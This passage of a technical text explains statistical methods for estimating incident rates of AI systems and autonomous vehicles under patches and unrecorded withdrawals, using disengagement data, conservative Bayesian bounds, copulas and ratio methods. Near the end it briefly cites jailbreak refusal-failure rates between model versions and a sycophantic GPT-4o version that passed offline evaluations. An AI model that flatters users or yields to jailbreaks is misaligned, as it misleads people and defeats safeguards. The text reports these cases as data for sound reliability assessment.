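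In the power-law example, the tenth month would bring 1.6 incidents with minimal repair, or 10 if a major rewrite reset the system's effective age to zero. Imperfect repair models allow any value in between. For instance, an update that reduced the effective age from nine months to four would lead to 2.4 incidents that month.

Pan and colleagues count retraining, policy revisions and tighter controls on an AI system's actions as repairs. They would also count every change a self-improving system makes to itself as a repair, give it its own version number, and compare incidents before and after it. Retraining seems more likely than a one-line fix to give the system the incident rate of a newer one, since it can alter the system's response to almost any input.

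A growth curve models the incident rate as a function of time alone, so it will fit a falling rate whether repairs are improving the fleet or the operator keeps withdrawing the worst deployments.

### Disengagements in California

Hong and colleagues fitted these curves to the 479 disengagements in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Rates in that period ranged from 0.083 per thousand miles for Waymo to 0.593 for Zoox. The disengagements had exact dates, but mileage was available only as monthly totals, so they spread each month's miles evenly over its days.

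*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes the public repository that now holds the cleaned data. Pan and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a simpler model, in which each manufacturer's rate per mile changes by a constant percentage each month. They also allowed for overdispersion, the excess variation in Waymo's and Pony AI's counts. The table compares the two analyses, with 95% intervals calculated from Pan and colleagues' standard errors.

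| Manufacturer | Best standard curve (Hong and colleagues) | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end | Monthly change (Pan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Gompertz | About 0.1 to 0.05 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | Gompertz | About 0.2 to 0.05 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | Weibull | About 10 to 0.1 | −13.6% (−20.4% to −6.2%) |
| Zoox | Musa-Okumoto, reduced to a constant rate | About 0.6 throughout | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

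In each analysis, Cruise and Pony AI improved and Zoox did not, but the results for Waymo differ. Hong and colleagues found that Waymo's rate roughly halved. In the reanalysis, Waymo's slope is 1.9 standard errors below zero if the counts follow the Poisson model, but only 1.3 after allowing for overdispersion. The estimate that allows for overdispersion is compatible with anything from a 70% fall to a rise of about a quarter over the two years. Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor Waymo's rate rather than reporting progress.

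Part of the disagreement may come from the shape of the curve. The parameters that Hong and colleagues report for Waymo imply a rate that rises from 0.076 to 0.094 over the first eight months and then falls to 0.056. A constant monthly percentage change can't describe a rise followed by a fall. But the Musa-Okumoto curve, which can only fall, fits Waymo's data almost as well, so the early rise is also uncertain.

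Pony AI's hundredfold improvement depends heavily on two cars. All the disengagements in the first 200 days came from these cars, which each drove only about 10 miles a day. Even if both drove every day, they covered about 4,000 miles, or 2% of the company's total. Hong and colleagues found that no standard curve fitted the company's record well. A more flexible curve fitted better, but with a very wide margin of error.

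#### Vehicles that left the fleet

The average Cruise vehicle was active for only 6.8 of the 24 months, and the average Waymo vehicle for 12.6. Cruise tested 304 vehicles in total but had about 87 on the road in a typical month. If the companies had retired the vehicles with the most disengagements, their rates would have fallen even if the software had stayed the same.

Hong and colleagues' frailty estimates count against this explanation, since it matters which vehicles leave only if some are more prone to disengagements than others. The estimated variance between vehicles of the same manufacturer was 0.02 for Zoox and practically zero for the other three manufacturers, and none of the estimates differed significantly from zero.

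The frailty test has limited power, however, because Cruise had only about one disengagement for every two vehicles. If all its vehicles had driven the same distance, the standard error of the frailty variance would be about 0.16, so the analysis could easily have missed a variance of 0.11, the figure for the air-conditioning systems on jet airplanes.

A variance that small could not explain Cruise's decline. Suppose a vehicle's chance of leaving is proportional to its frailty, and no new vehicles join. Under the gamma model, when a share $S$ of the original fleet remains, the average frailty of those vehicles is $S^{\varphi}$. With a variance $\varphi$ of 0.11, losing 90% of the fleet would lower the rate by 22%. Cruise's rate fell by about three-quarters. With the same loss, that would require a variance of 0.6, almost four standard errors above the estimate.

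Replacing a whole generation of vehicles is harder to rule out. If Cruise had driven older models in 2018 and newer ones in 2019, the vehicles on the road at any one time would have been alike, so the estimated frailty would be close to zero. An improvement that came from new hardware would then appear in the growth curve as an improvement in the software. Moving the tests to easier roads would have the same effect. The data don't include the vehicle model, speed or type of road. An analyst could still compare early and late rates for the vehicles that were active in both years, which would remove the effect of new hardware but not of easier roads.

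Pan and colleagues list changes in the fleet and in the mix of routes as possible reasons for the overdispersion. They also point out that a disengagement depends on a human decision, so the data leave out dangerous behavior when the driver did not take over. The disengagement rate could therefore fall because drivers had come to trust the car.

### How much an old version's record counts

A developer that has just patched a system has plenty of operating data on the old version and almost none on the new one. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict. Small changes can drastically reduce reliability but rarely do, so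 the old version's record should still count as some evidence about the new one.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) are closer to the standard. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, they argue that any change to the software restarts the test unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. They compare two programs that each run for 10,000 hours, one without failure and the other with 10 failures, all since fixed. Neither has a known defect at the end, but we should expect the second program to fail again in new ways. Under a power law with $b = 0.5$, for example, it would fail about four more times in the next 10,000 hours.

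#### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strigini, Zhao and their colleagues have developed conservative Bayesian inference, a method of combining old and new evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to autonomous vehicles. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. The conservative version requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then finds the prior distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the least favorable result.

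Salako and colleagues give an example in which a company wants to show that its car causes fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the rate of US drivers. Before testing, it is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above the limit. The odds that the car meets the limit start at 9 to 1, and after $n$ miles without a fatality they are

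$$9 \times e^{(10^{-8}-10^{-10})\,n}.$$

Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 75.5 million miles. The usual calculation, which does not use the initial belief, would require 300 million.

To use an older version's record, an assessor also needs a probability that the new version is no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that these beliefs prove little without tests of the new version. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is still 0.111, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that it always fails. Ten successful tests of the new system reduce this to 0.005, and a thousand reduce it to 0.00104. No number of tests can bring it below 0.001 unless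 the assessor also believes that the old system might have been perfect.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old version's distribution of failure probabilities as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about 0.001. After the new system passes 100,000 tests, this prior gives it an expected failure probability of 0.000009, but the worst case is 0.000026, almost three times as high. The prior is optimistic because the improvement might have turned a very unreliable system, which testing would soon expose, into a moderately unreliable one that can pass many tests.

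#### When more good experience lowers confidence

Salako and colleagues found that more safe miles with an old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. Assuming 90% confidence that each version meets its target and 95% confidence that the new one is no worse, confidence in the new version peaked at about 460 million safe miles with the old one, then fell as safe miles increased. It fell because these beliefs allow the new version to be bad precisely when the old one is extremely good, and a very long safe record makes that case more likely.

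Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The new version must have the same probability $\phi$ of being no worse whatever the old version's true failure rate. As the old version's safe record grows without limit, the odds that the new version meets its target approach

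$$\frac{\phi}{1-\phi} \times e^{(10^{-8}-10^{-10})\,n}$$

for the car in the example, where $n$ now counts only miles driven by the new version. If $\phi$ is 0.95, the odds start at 19 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Even an endless safe record with the old version is therefore worth no more than 75.5 million miles with the new one. The limit depends on how sure the assessor is that the change did no harm.

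For a patch, $\phi$ could be estimated from the share of similar patches that made the system worse. Unconditional improvement is easiest to defend for a change such as adding a safety monitor that can only stop dangerous actions, because the remaining failures are a subset of the old ones. It would be hard to defend for a retrained language model. These results also assume that the old version had no failures, but developers often patch an AI system because it had an incident.

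#### Objections to the method

Daniels and Tudor object to the statistical model behind such calculations, in which every use of the software has the same chance of failure. A program that mishandles 29 February could run for 35,040 hours without a fault and fail the next day. They add that running a million copies for an hour each provides little evidence about what one copy will do after several days. Similarly, many short sessions with an AI agent may provide little evidence about how it will perform on a task that lasts a week.

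Supporters of the statistical approach reply that nobody knows when a program will meet an input that makes it fail, so probabilities are still appropriate. This defense is reasonable when test inputs resemble those in later use, but weaker after a patch that also changes how people use the system.

Defects also tend to cluster. Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical library in which about 80% of the components had no defects, so finding one defect in a component suggests that it contains others. An incident that leads to a patch is therefore also a reason to expect more problems in the same part of the system.

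The type of failure matters as well as the number. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that logs that record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For a monitor that decides when a car should brake, a failure can be a false alarm or a missed hazard. Suppose the monitor has two false alarms and two missed hazards in 50,000 decisions, and after a patch it has no false alarms and three missed hazards over the same number of decisions. The total falls from four to three, but the monitor misses more hazards.

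## When the reasons for withdrawal are not recorded: joint models, bounds and sensitivity analysis

An operator may withdraw systems without recording why. The analyst then has no recorded warnings to build weights from, and no grounds for the assumption behind random signs censoring, that staff catch early and late failures equally often. As a result, the same log can be consistent with very different incident rates.

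Suppose an operator follows 100 deployments for two months. Ten have an incident in the first month. At the end of that month the operator withdraws 30 of the other 90 and gives no reason. Of the 60 still in service, 6 have their first incident in month 2. The share of the fleet that would have had an incident without withdrawals depends on the 30:

| Withdrawn deployments that would have had an incident in month 2 | Share of the fleet with an incident within two months |
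|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 16% |
| 3 of 30, the same 10% as those in service | 19% |
| 15 of 30 | 31% |
| 30 of 30 | 46% |

All four rows produce the same log. A larger fleet doesn't narrow the range, because 100,000 deployments in the same proportions would still be compatible with anything from 16% to 46%.

### Tsiatis's theorem

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this problem is general. The paper is about animals exposed to several causes of death, where researchers observe only the time and cause of death. A model with independent causes can reproduce any such data exactly, and so can infinitely many models with dependent causes. A good fit is therefore no evidence of independence, and no test on the censored data alone can distinguish between the models.

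Tsiatis's example can be restated for AI systems. As in the maintenance models, $X$ is the time of a deployment's first incident if nobody intervenes, and $Z$ the time when the operator would withdraw it. Suppose that

$$P(X > x,\ Z > z) = e^{-0.1x - 0.2z - 0.02xz}.$$

Without withdrawals ($z = 0$), the incident rate is a constant 0.1 per month. Because of the last term, the operator tends to withdraw early the systems that would have run longest without an incident. The systems still in service after $t$ months therefore have an incident rate of $0.1 + 0.02t$, which reaches 0.3 at ten months. An analyst who assumes independence would estimate that 14% of systems get through ten months without an incident, when the true figure is 37%.

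A second fleet would have records indistinguishable from the first fleet's if its incident rate really did rise by 0.02 each month, its withdrawal rate rose in the same way, and the two were unrelated. The 14% would be correct for that fleet.

### Modeling one hidden factor behind both

One response is to assume a particular source of dependence. In a joint frailty model, a single unobserved factor $U_i$ affects both how often deployment $i$ has incidents and how soon the operator withdraws it:

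$$\text{incidents: } \lambda_i(t) = U_i\,\lambda_0(t), \qquad \text{withdrawal: } \alpha_i(t) = U_i^{\gamma}\,\alpha_0(t).$$

If $\gamma$ is zero, withdrawal carries no information about the frailty. If it is positive, the most incident-prone deployments leave first, and if it is negative, the safest do. For a deployment with incidents at times $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and observation until $C$, the likelihood is an average over all possible frailties $u$:

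$$L_i = \int \left\{\prod_{j=1}^{n} u\,\lambda_0(t_j)\right\} \left\{u^{\gamma}\alpha_0(C)\right\}^{w_i} e^{-u\Lambda_0(C) - u^{\gamma}A_0(C)}\, g(u)\,du.$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 if the operator withdrew the deployment and 0 if the study ended first, $\Lambda_0$ and $A_0$ are the accumulated baseline rates, and $g$ is the assumed distribution of frailties.

Repeated incidents make the model estimable. If some deployments keep having incidents while others have none, the frailty variance must be large. If the operator withdrew mostly deployments with many earlier incidents, $\gamma$ must be positive. When the log stops at each deployment's first incident, this information is missing, and the estimates depend on the assumed shapes of $g$ and the baseline rates.

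The model also implies how much more dangerous the withdrawn systems are. With the gamma distribution used earlier, variance $\varphi$, constant baseline rates and $\gamma = 1$, a withdrawal raises the expected frailty by as much as one more incident would. If two deployments have each had $n$ incidents in the same number of months and the operator withdraws only one of them, the ratio of their expected incident rates is

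$$1 + \frac{\varphi}{1+\varphi n}.$$

Warehouse E's robots were withdrawn after one month without a collision because staff expected an accident. With baseline rates of 0.125 collisions and 0.05 withdrawals per month and $\varphi = 1$, the model gives E a later collision rate of 0.21 per month, twice the 0.11 for a site still in service after one month without a collision. Among sites with four earlier collisions, the rate for withdrawn sites would be only 1.2 times the rate for those still in service, because four collisions already show that a site is dangerous.

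These ratios depend on the assumption that the hidden factor is permanent. If E's staff acted because a camera had just come loose, the danger was new. The rate could then be ten times higher, and a frailty estimated from earlier collisions would not reflect the increase.

Cook and colleagues object that joint frailty models for patients keep the event intensity above zero after death, so the models don't correspond to any plausible physical process. They add that the marginal rate becomes a complicated function of the treatment, which makes it hard to say what a drug does on average. The first objection is weaker for AI systems, because an operator could have left a withdrawn system running. It still applies to a count of incidents under the withdrawal policy, where the rate after withdrawal has to be zero.

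### Bounds that assume nothing about withdrawal

An analyst who doesn't trust any model of the withdrawals can report the whole range that the log allows. Peterson derived the limits in 1976. For the probability of an incident by time $t$, they are

$$P(X \le t,\ X < Z)\ \le\ P(X \le t)\ \le\ P(\min(X,Z) \le t).$$

The lower limit counts only the incidents in the log, which assumes that no withdrawn system would have had one by then. The upper limit assumes that every withdrawn system would have had an incident right after it was withdrawn. For the fleet of 100, these limits are 16% and 46%, shown in the first and last rows of the table.

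Bedford and Meilijson (1995), in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, give an example with ten machines. Five failed, at times 2, 4.5, 5, 7.5 and 7.8, and the other five were removed from service at 1, 1.5, 3.1, 4.2 and 6.1. By time 5 there had been three failures and four removals, so the probability of failure by then lies between 30% and 70%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which assumes that removal is independent of failure, is 47.5%. By time 7.8 the bounds are 50% and 100%.

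The limits apply to first incidents. For repeated incidents there is no upper limit, since a withdrawn system could have had any number of them if it had stayed in use.

Further assumptions can narrow the range. Bedford and Meilijson point out that observed failures also set a floor for each interval. If 6% of a fleet had an observed first incident in month 2, at least 6% would have had one that month without withdrawals. They combine this floor with the assumption of a constant failure rate. In their example, inspectors reject at the outset every machine that would fail before a certain age. When that age equals the average life, any rate from 14% to 100% of the true one fits Peterson's limits alone, but only the true rate also fits the floor. If the inspectors look further ahead than the average life, some lower rates are possible again.

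This precision depends on the rate being constant and on having a lot of data. In the borderline case, the error shrinks with the sixth root of the number of machines, so halving it takes 64 times as many machines. A developer that screens out sites likely to have early incidents would create similar records, but could rarely rely on the rate being constant.

#### Bounds on comparisons

Bounds on a comparison can be more useful than bounds on a single rate. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom, 2025) studies how a trait such as age affects the chance of an event by a chosen date. It assumes a form for that relationship but nothing about censoring. The method tests each candidate value of the effect and rejects it if the implied probabilities fall outside Peterson's limits by more than chance would explain. The remaining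 values form the interval.

In one set of simulations, a one-unit increase in the trait multiplied the event rate by 2.7, which is a true effect of 1 on the log scale. The table gives the average 95% intervals for 2,000 subjects.

| Who tends to leave early | 30% censored | 65% censored |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 0.51 to 1.29 | −0.05 to 2.14 |
| Subjects with early events | 0.66 to 1.40 | 0.26 to 2.11 |
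| Subjects with late events | 0.50 to 1.35 | −0.25 to 5.00 |

With 30% censoring, the intervals show that the trait raises the risk but leave the size of the increase uncertain. With 65% censoring, they exclude zero only when the subjects most at risk leave early.

Willems and colleagues also apply the method to black men with pancreatic cancer. For localized cancers, the intervals show that both older age and a larger tumor raised the risk of dying within six months. At 12 and 18 months, the interval for tumor size included zero, because Peterson's limits widen as more people leave the study. An analyst comparing two AI systems might likewise be able to tell which has more first incidents in the early months but not later in the year.

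### Assuming a strength of dependence

An analyst can try several strengths of dependence between independence and the widest bounds, and see how the estimate changes. One tool for this is a copula, a function that combines two distributions into a joint one. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025) describes the copula-graphic estimator, which Zheng and Klein introduced in 1995 and Rivest and Wells later put into explicit form.

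For the widely used Archimedean copulas, a generator function $\phi$ links the chance of being in service without an incident to the separate distributions of incidents and withdrawals:

$$\phi\{P(X>t,\,Z>t)\} = \phi\{P(X>t)\} + \phi\{P(Z>t)\}.$$

Suppose there are $N$ deployments, and just before time $t_j$, when $d_j$ of them have a first incident, $n_j$ are still in service without one. The estimated probability of no incident by time $t$ is

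$$\hat S(t) = \phi^{-1}\left(\sum_{t_j \le t}\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{n_j-d_j}{N}\right) - \phi\!\left(\frac{n_j}{N}\right)\right]\right).$$

If $\phi(u) = -\ln u$, the two times are independent and the formula gives the Kaplan-Meier estimate.

The Clayton copula uses $\phi(u) = u^{-\theta} - 1$. For the fleet of 100 with $\theta = 2$, the first month contributes $0.9^{-2} - 1 = 0.235$ and the second contributes $0.54^{-2} - 0.6^{-2} = 0.652$. Together they give $\hat S = (1 + 0.886)^{-1/2} = 0.73$, so 27% of the fleet would have had an incident.

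Analysts usually express the strength of dependence as Kendall's $\tau$. For two deployments chosen at random, $\tau$ is the probability that the one due for the earlier incident is also due for the earlier withdrawal, minus the probability that it isn't. A value of 0.5 means that the order of incidents matches the order of withdrawals in 75% of pairs. The next table gives the estimated share of the fleet with an incident for two copula families.

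| Kendall's $\tau$ | Clayton copula | Frank copula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 42% | 44% |

As $\tau$ approaches 1, both columns approach Peterson's upper limit of 46%. The choice of copula family matters most at intermediate values of $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$, 37% of the withdrawn deployments would have had an incident in month 2 under the Clayton copula, and 50% under the Frank copula.

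Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, used this approach to compare readmissions to intensive care between Indigenous and other patients in Australia. Patients who die can't be readmitted, and the same hidden illness could cause either death or readmission. Plečko assumed a positive $\tau$ on medical grounds and repeated the analysis with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The estimates suggested more readmissions among Indigenous patients, but the confidence intervals were too wide for firm conclusions about the size of the effects. Plečko acknowledges that the copula family is a further assumption, which varying $\tau$ does not test.

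### Estimating the dependence from the same records

Some statisticians estimate $\tau$ instead of assuming it. Tsiatis's theorem allows the incident and withdrawal times to have any distributions, so restricting those distributions can make the dependence identifiable. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which data on explanatory variables also make it identifiable in two standard types of regression model.

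Zhang, Jung and Nam (2026), in *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter*, assume that the event and censoring times follow exponential, Weibull or log-normal distributions. Their method looks for the parameters that best match five features of the data: the share of records that end in an event, and the mean and variance of the logarithm of time for events and for censored records. It repeats this search on many resampled datasets, each time selecting one of four ranges of $\tau$. A final search looks for the best value within the range selected most often.

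In repeated simulations, the average estimates were within 0.06 of the true $\tau$, and the 95% intervals covered it 92% to 98% of the time. Maximum likelihood, the more usual method, was unstable. In a test where the times were independent, so that the true $\tau$ was 0, it gave an estimate of 0.27 with an interval from 0.10 to 0.89, while the new method gave 0.005. The new method needed 1,000 to 2,000 subjects to distinguish a $\tau$ of 0.3 from 0.5, and few AI operators have that many separately managed deployments.

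Two features of the simulations favor the new method. The simulated times came from the distributions it assumes, so the results don't show what happens when those are wrong. The true values (0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8) also all lie well inside the four ranges that receive votes. Once the method picks the right range, the error can't exceed 0.15. A true value of 0.4, on the border between two ranges, would have been a harder test.

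Zhang and colleagues also analyzed a trial of HIV treatments with 1,054 patients, of whom 284 reached the main endpoint, a serious worsening of the disease or death. They estimated a $\tau$ of 0.31 between that endpoint and the end of observation. An earlier analysis, which treated only the 381 patients who withdrew as dependently censored, estimated 0.46. Zhang and colleagues also treated the 389 patients still being followed when the trial closed as dependently censored, although they accept that closing a study is normally unrelated to patients' health.

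In this trial, setting $\tau$ to 0.31 instead of assuming independence made little difference. The combination treatment cut the rate of the endpoint by an estimated 50%, compared with 51% under independence. With an assumed $\tau$ of 0.8, the estimated reduction was 31%.

The two fleets built from Tsiatis's example show how much such estimates depend on the chosen form. An analyst who assumes a constant incident rate will conclude that withdrawals depend on incidents, while one who allows the rates to rise steadily with age can conclude that they don't. Both models fit perfectly, so the assumption about aging determines the conclusion. That assumption is especially hard to defend for AI systems, because patches and changes in use can make incident rates rise or fall.

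Choosing the $\tau$ that gives the most accurate predictions isn't a reliable alternative. Lillelund and colleagues simulated 10,000 subjects, half of them censored, to test a copula-based measure of prediction error. The measure was less sensitive to dependent censoring than one based on IPCW, even when they used the wrong copula family. But it did not always come closest to the true error when given the true $\tau$.

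### The ratio method

Few people who run AI systems could say whether $\tau$ is nearer 0.3 or 0.5. They may have a better idea of how much more dangerous the withdrawn systems were than the rest. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*, base their method on this comparison. Their ratio is

$$\rho(t) = \frac{\text{rate of first incidents at time } t \text{ among deployments withdrawn earlier}}{\text{rate of first incidents at time } t \text{ among deployments still in service}}.$$

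The top line is hypothetical, since it refers to systems that are no longer running. With a constant ratio, the estimated probability of no incident by time $t$ is

$$\hat S_\rho(t) = \frac{1}{N}\left\{n(t) + \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} c_k \prod_{i=k+1}^{d} \frac{n_i - 1}{n_i - 1 + \rho}\right\}.$$

Here $n(t)$ is the number still in service without an incident after time $t$, $d$ is the number of incidents so far, $n_i$ is the number in service just before the $i$-th incident, and $c_k$ is the number withdrawn between incidents $k$ and $k+1$. Each withdrawn deployment stays in the calculation, and its chance of having had no incident falls every time a deployment in service has an incident. This chance falls faster when $\rho$ is larger.

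For the fleet of 100, a ratio of 1 gives the Kaplan-Meier estimate that 19% of the fleet has an incident. The estimate rises to 28% with a ratio of 5 and 35% with a ratio of 10. Ratios of zero and infinity give Peterson's limits.

Slud and Rubinstein applied the method to 167 men in a prostate cancer study who had died of cardiovascular causes. They treated the 113 fatal heart attacks as events and the 54 deaths from strokes or pulmonary embolisms as censoring. The table gives the estimated share of men who would not yet have had a fatal heart attack.

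| Months | Kaplan-Meier | Ratio between 1/2 and 2 | Peterson's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.788 | 0.781 to 0.792 | 0.719 to 0.796 |
| 30 | 0.577 | 0.550 to 0.595 | 0.449 to 0.617 |
| 51 | 0.310 | 0.257 to 0.358 | 0.174 to 0.431 |

Limiting the ratio to between 1/2 and 2 makes the range at 51 months about 60% narrower. Adjusting for eight recorded traits, including age and blood pressure, changed the Kaplan-Meier estimates by at most 0.006. The causes of death could still be linked in a way these traits don't capture, and Slud and Rubinstein thought this plausible in these patients.

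They also found that the Kaplan-Meier estimate was often nearly right even when censoring was related to risk. Serious errors required both heavy censoring and a strong relation between the two. In one of their examples, the population had five equal-sized groups, and those with higher death rates had proportionally higher censoring rates. At the time when true survival was 20%, the Kaplan-Meier estimate was 31%. When the safest groups had the highest censoring rates instead, the estimate was 9%.

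Incidents and withdrawals can be dependent even when the ratio is exactly 1. *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring* (Gueye, Helali and Wade, 2026) studies models in which one shock can cause an event and end observation at the same moment. For example, a power failure might make a robot crash and lead its operator to retire it that day. If the log counts such cases as incidents, the usual estimate of the incident rate is correct in these models, because a withdrawal without an incident gives no information about what would have happened later.

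In one version of the model, if 40% of records end in an incident, the withdrawal rate could be anywhere from 60% to 100% of the rate at which records end. A separate code for incidents that coincide with withdrawals would remove this uncertainty.

#### The tipping point

With repeated incidents and roughly constant rates, the ratio method reduces to simple arithmetic. Suppose a fleet had 20 incidents in 1,000 months of service, or 0.020 per month, and withdrawals cost it another 500 months before the end of the study. If the withdrawn systems would have had $r$ times the observed rate, the rate for the whole fleet without withdrawals is

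$$\frac{20 + 500 \times 0.020\,r}{1{,}500} = \frac{20 + 10r}{1{,}500}.$$

| Ratio $r$ | Incidents in the 500 lost months | Overall rate per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.020 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.080 |

If a contract or regulator sets a limit of 0.03 incidents per month, the fleet exceeds it when the ratio is above 2.5. This is the tipping point. In general, if the observed rate is $\hat\lambda$, the limit is $L$ and withdrawals removed a share $v$ of the total months, it is

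$$r^* = 1 + \frac{L/\hat\lambda - 1}{v}.$$

The result depends heavily on the share of months lost. If the fleet had lost 100 months to withdrawals instead of 500, the withdrawn systems would need 6.5 times the observed rate to push the fleet over the limit.

Chance variation also affects the tipping point. With 20 incidents, the 95% interval for the observed rate runs from 0.012 to 0.031 per month. The tipping point is 5.4 at the lower end of that interval and 0.9 at the upper end, where the fleet would exceed the limit even if the withdrawn systems were no worse than the others. An operator that reports only a tipping point of 2.5 would therefore overstate its precision.

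### Choosing a range for the ratio

A tipping point of 2.5 is reassuring only if there is reason to think the withdrawn systems were less than 2.5 times as dangerous. Slud and Rubinstein suggest comparing the best available predictors of risk between the subjects lost to follow-up and those who remain, and using the difference to guess limits for the ratio. For AI systems, those predictors could come from monitor logs and from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

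#### Monitor logs

An automatic monitor may have logged a system's alerts even if nobody recorded why the operator withdrew it. Suppose the withdrawn deployments had 12 alerts per 1,000 sessions and the others had 4. Dividing 12 by 4 gives an estimate of 3 for the ratio, but this estimate may need two corrections.

If a burst of alerts led to the withdrawals, counting that burst exaggerates how dangerous the systems usually were. The analyst should use the alerts from earlier months instead, just as one would leave out the bad month before a patch. Alerts may also not be proportional to incidents, but the deployments still in service can show how the two are related. If those with three times as many alerts have only twice as many incidents, a ratio of 2 is a better guess than 3.

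In the example, a ratio of 2 gives an overall rate of 0.027, just under the limit. If the relation between alerts and incidents is too weak to rule out ratios from 1.5 to 4, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.023 to 0.040. The analyst would then have to report that the evidence doesn't show whether the fleet meets the limit.

False alarms pull the ratio toward 1. If half of the lost months belong to systems with the observed rate and half to systems with eight times that rate, the ratio for the withdrawn group is 4.5. Interviews with the staff who made the withdrawal decisions might at least show whether false alarms were common.

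#### Red-team results

A developer can run the same tests on withdrawn and remaining versions, including versions that no customer uses any more. The ratio of their failure rates is not the same as the ratio of their incident rates, but it is easier to carry over to real use than either failure rate alone, because the difficulty of the tests affects both versions.

In the earlier OpenAI jailbreak tests, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse almost five times as often as GPT-6 Astra, but most users never attempt a jailbreak. If jailbreaks caused a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's incidents and the models were otherwise equally safe, GPT-5.6 Sol would have about 1.4 times as many incidents overall. A ratio near 5 would be more reasonable for a count limited to cybersecurity misuse, provided attackers used both models in similar ways.

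A developer with several versions in service could check how well its tests predict incidents by comparing the ratio of test failures with the ratio of incident rates in use for each pair of versions. If pairs with a test ratio near 3 had incident ratios between 1.5 and 5, that would be a defensible range for the incident ratio of a withdrawn version with a similar test ratio. This check can't cover faults that the tests miss. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o had looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, so a test ratio based on them would have been close to 1.

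The ratio also depends on the conditions under which the systems would have kept running. A robot that brakes late may be five times as dangerous as the others if nothing changes, but only twice as dangerous with a supervisor beside it. The analyst should specify these conditions, and should choose the range of ratios before calculating the overall rate. An analyst who has already seen the results may be tempted to choose a range that stops just short of the tipping point.

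## Missing incident reports and follow-up after withdrawal

Most corrections for withdrawal start from a full list of deployments, including those that never had an incident. Public databases of AI incidents contain a system only once something has gone wrong. If 1,000 systems average 0.2 incidents a year, about 819 will have none in a given year, and the other 181 will have 200 incidents between them. The average for systems on that year's list is

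$$\frac{0.2}{1-e^{-0.2}} \approx 1.10,$$

more than five times the true rate. Systems ten times as safe, with 0.02 incidents a year, would average 1.01 on such a list, so a tenfold difference in safety would look like a difference of 9%. If operators withdraw every system at its first incident, each listed system has exactly one, whatever the true rate.

An analyst can use the formula to work back from 1.10 to 0.2, but only if all systems share one constant rate. Suppose half of them can't have incidents at all and the other half average 0.4 a year. The listed systems then average 1.21, and working back from that gives 0.4, twice the true average. Correcting for this truncation requires a count of the systems in use from another source.

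### Counts from news reports

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection that relies largely on press coverage. It held 1,200 incidents by October 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared its entries on autonomous vehicles with California's mandatory records. Companies that test these vehicles in California must report each collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year.

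Abraham and colleagues sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and trend of the incident counts. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of 85 months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.062.$$

Gaps in press coverage account for much of the disagreement between the AIID and the Californian data. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that the Californian data never entered, so agreement could not have exceeded 46%. The AIID also included incidents involving Teslas under human supervision and some cars outside California. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that press reports can't replace mandatory reports than that press reports are misleading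 in the months they cover.

The Californian series also had a break in August 2023 that the AIID series lacked. Abraham and colleagues suggest that it reflects the suspension of Cruise, but the suspension came in October. In August, the state halved Cruise's driverless fleet in San Francisco, which may explain the timing better.

Abraham and colleagues could identify Cruise's exit by reading the individual AIID reports. They assumed that developers rarely make their cars more dangerous and that incident numbers therefore mostly follow miles driven. This assumption is sensible for finding out when a deployment began or ended, but it doesn't help estimate how dangerous the deployment was, because it takes for granted that the risk hardly changed.

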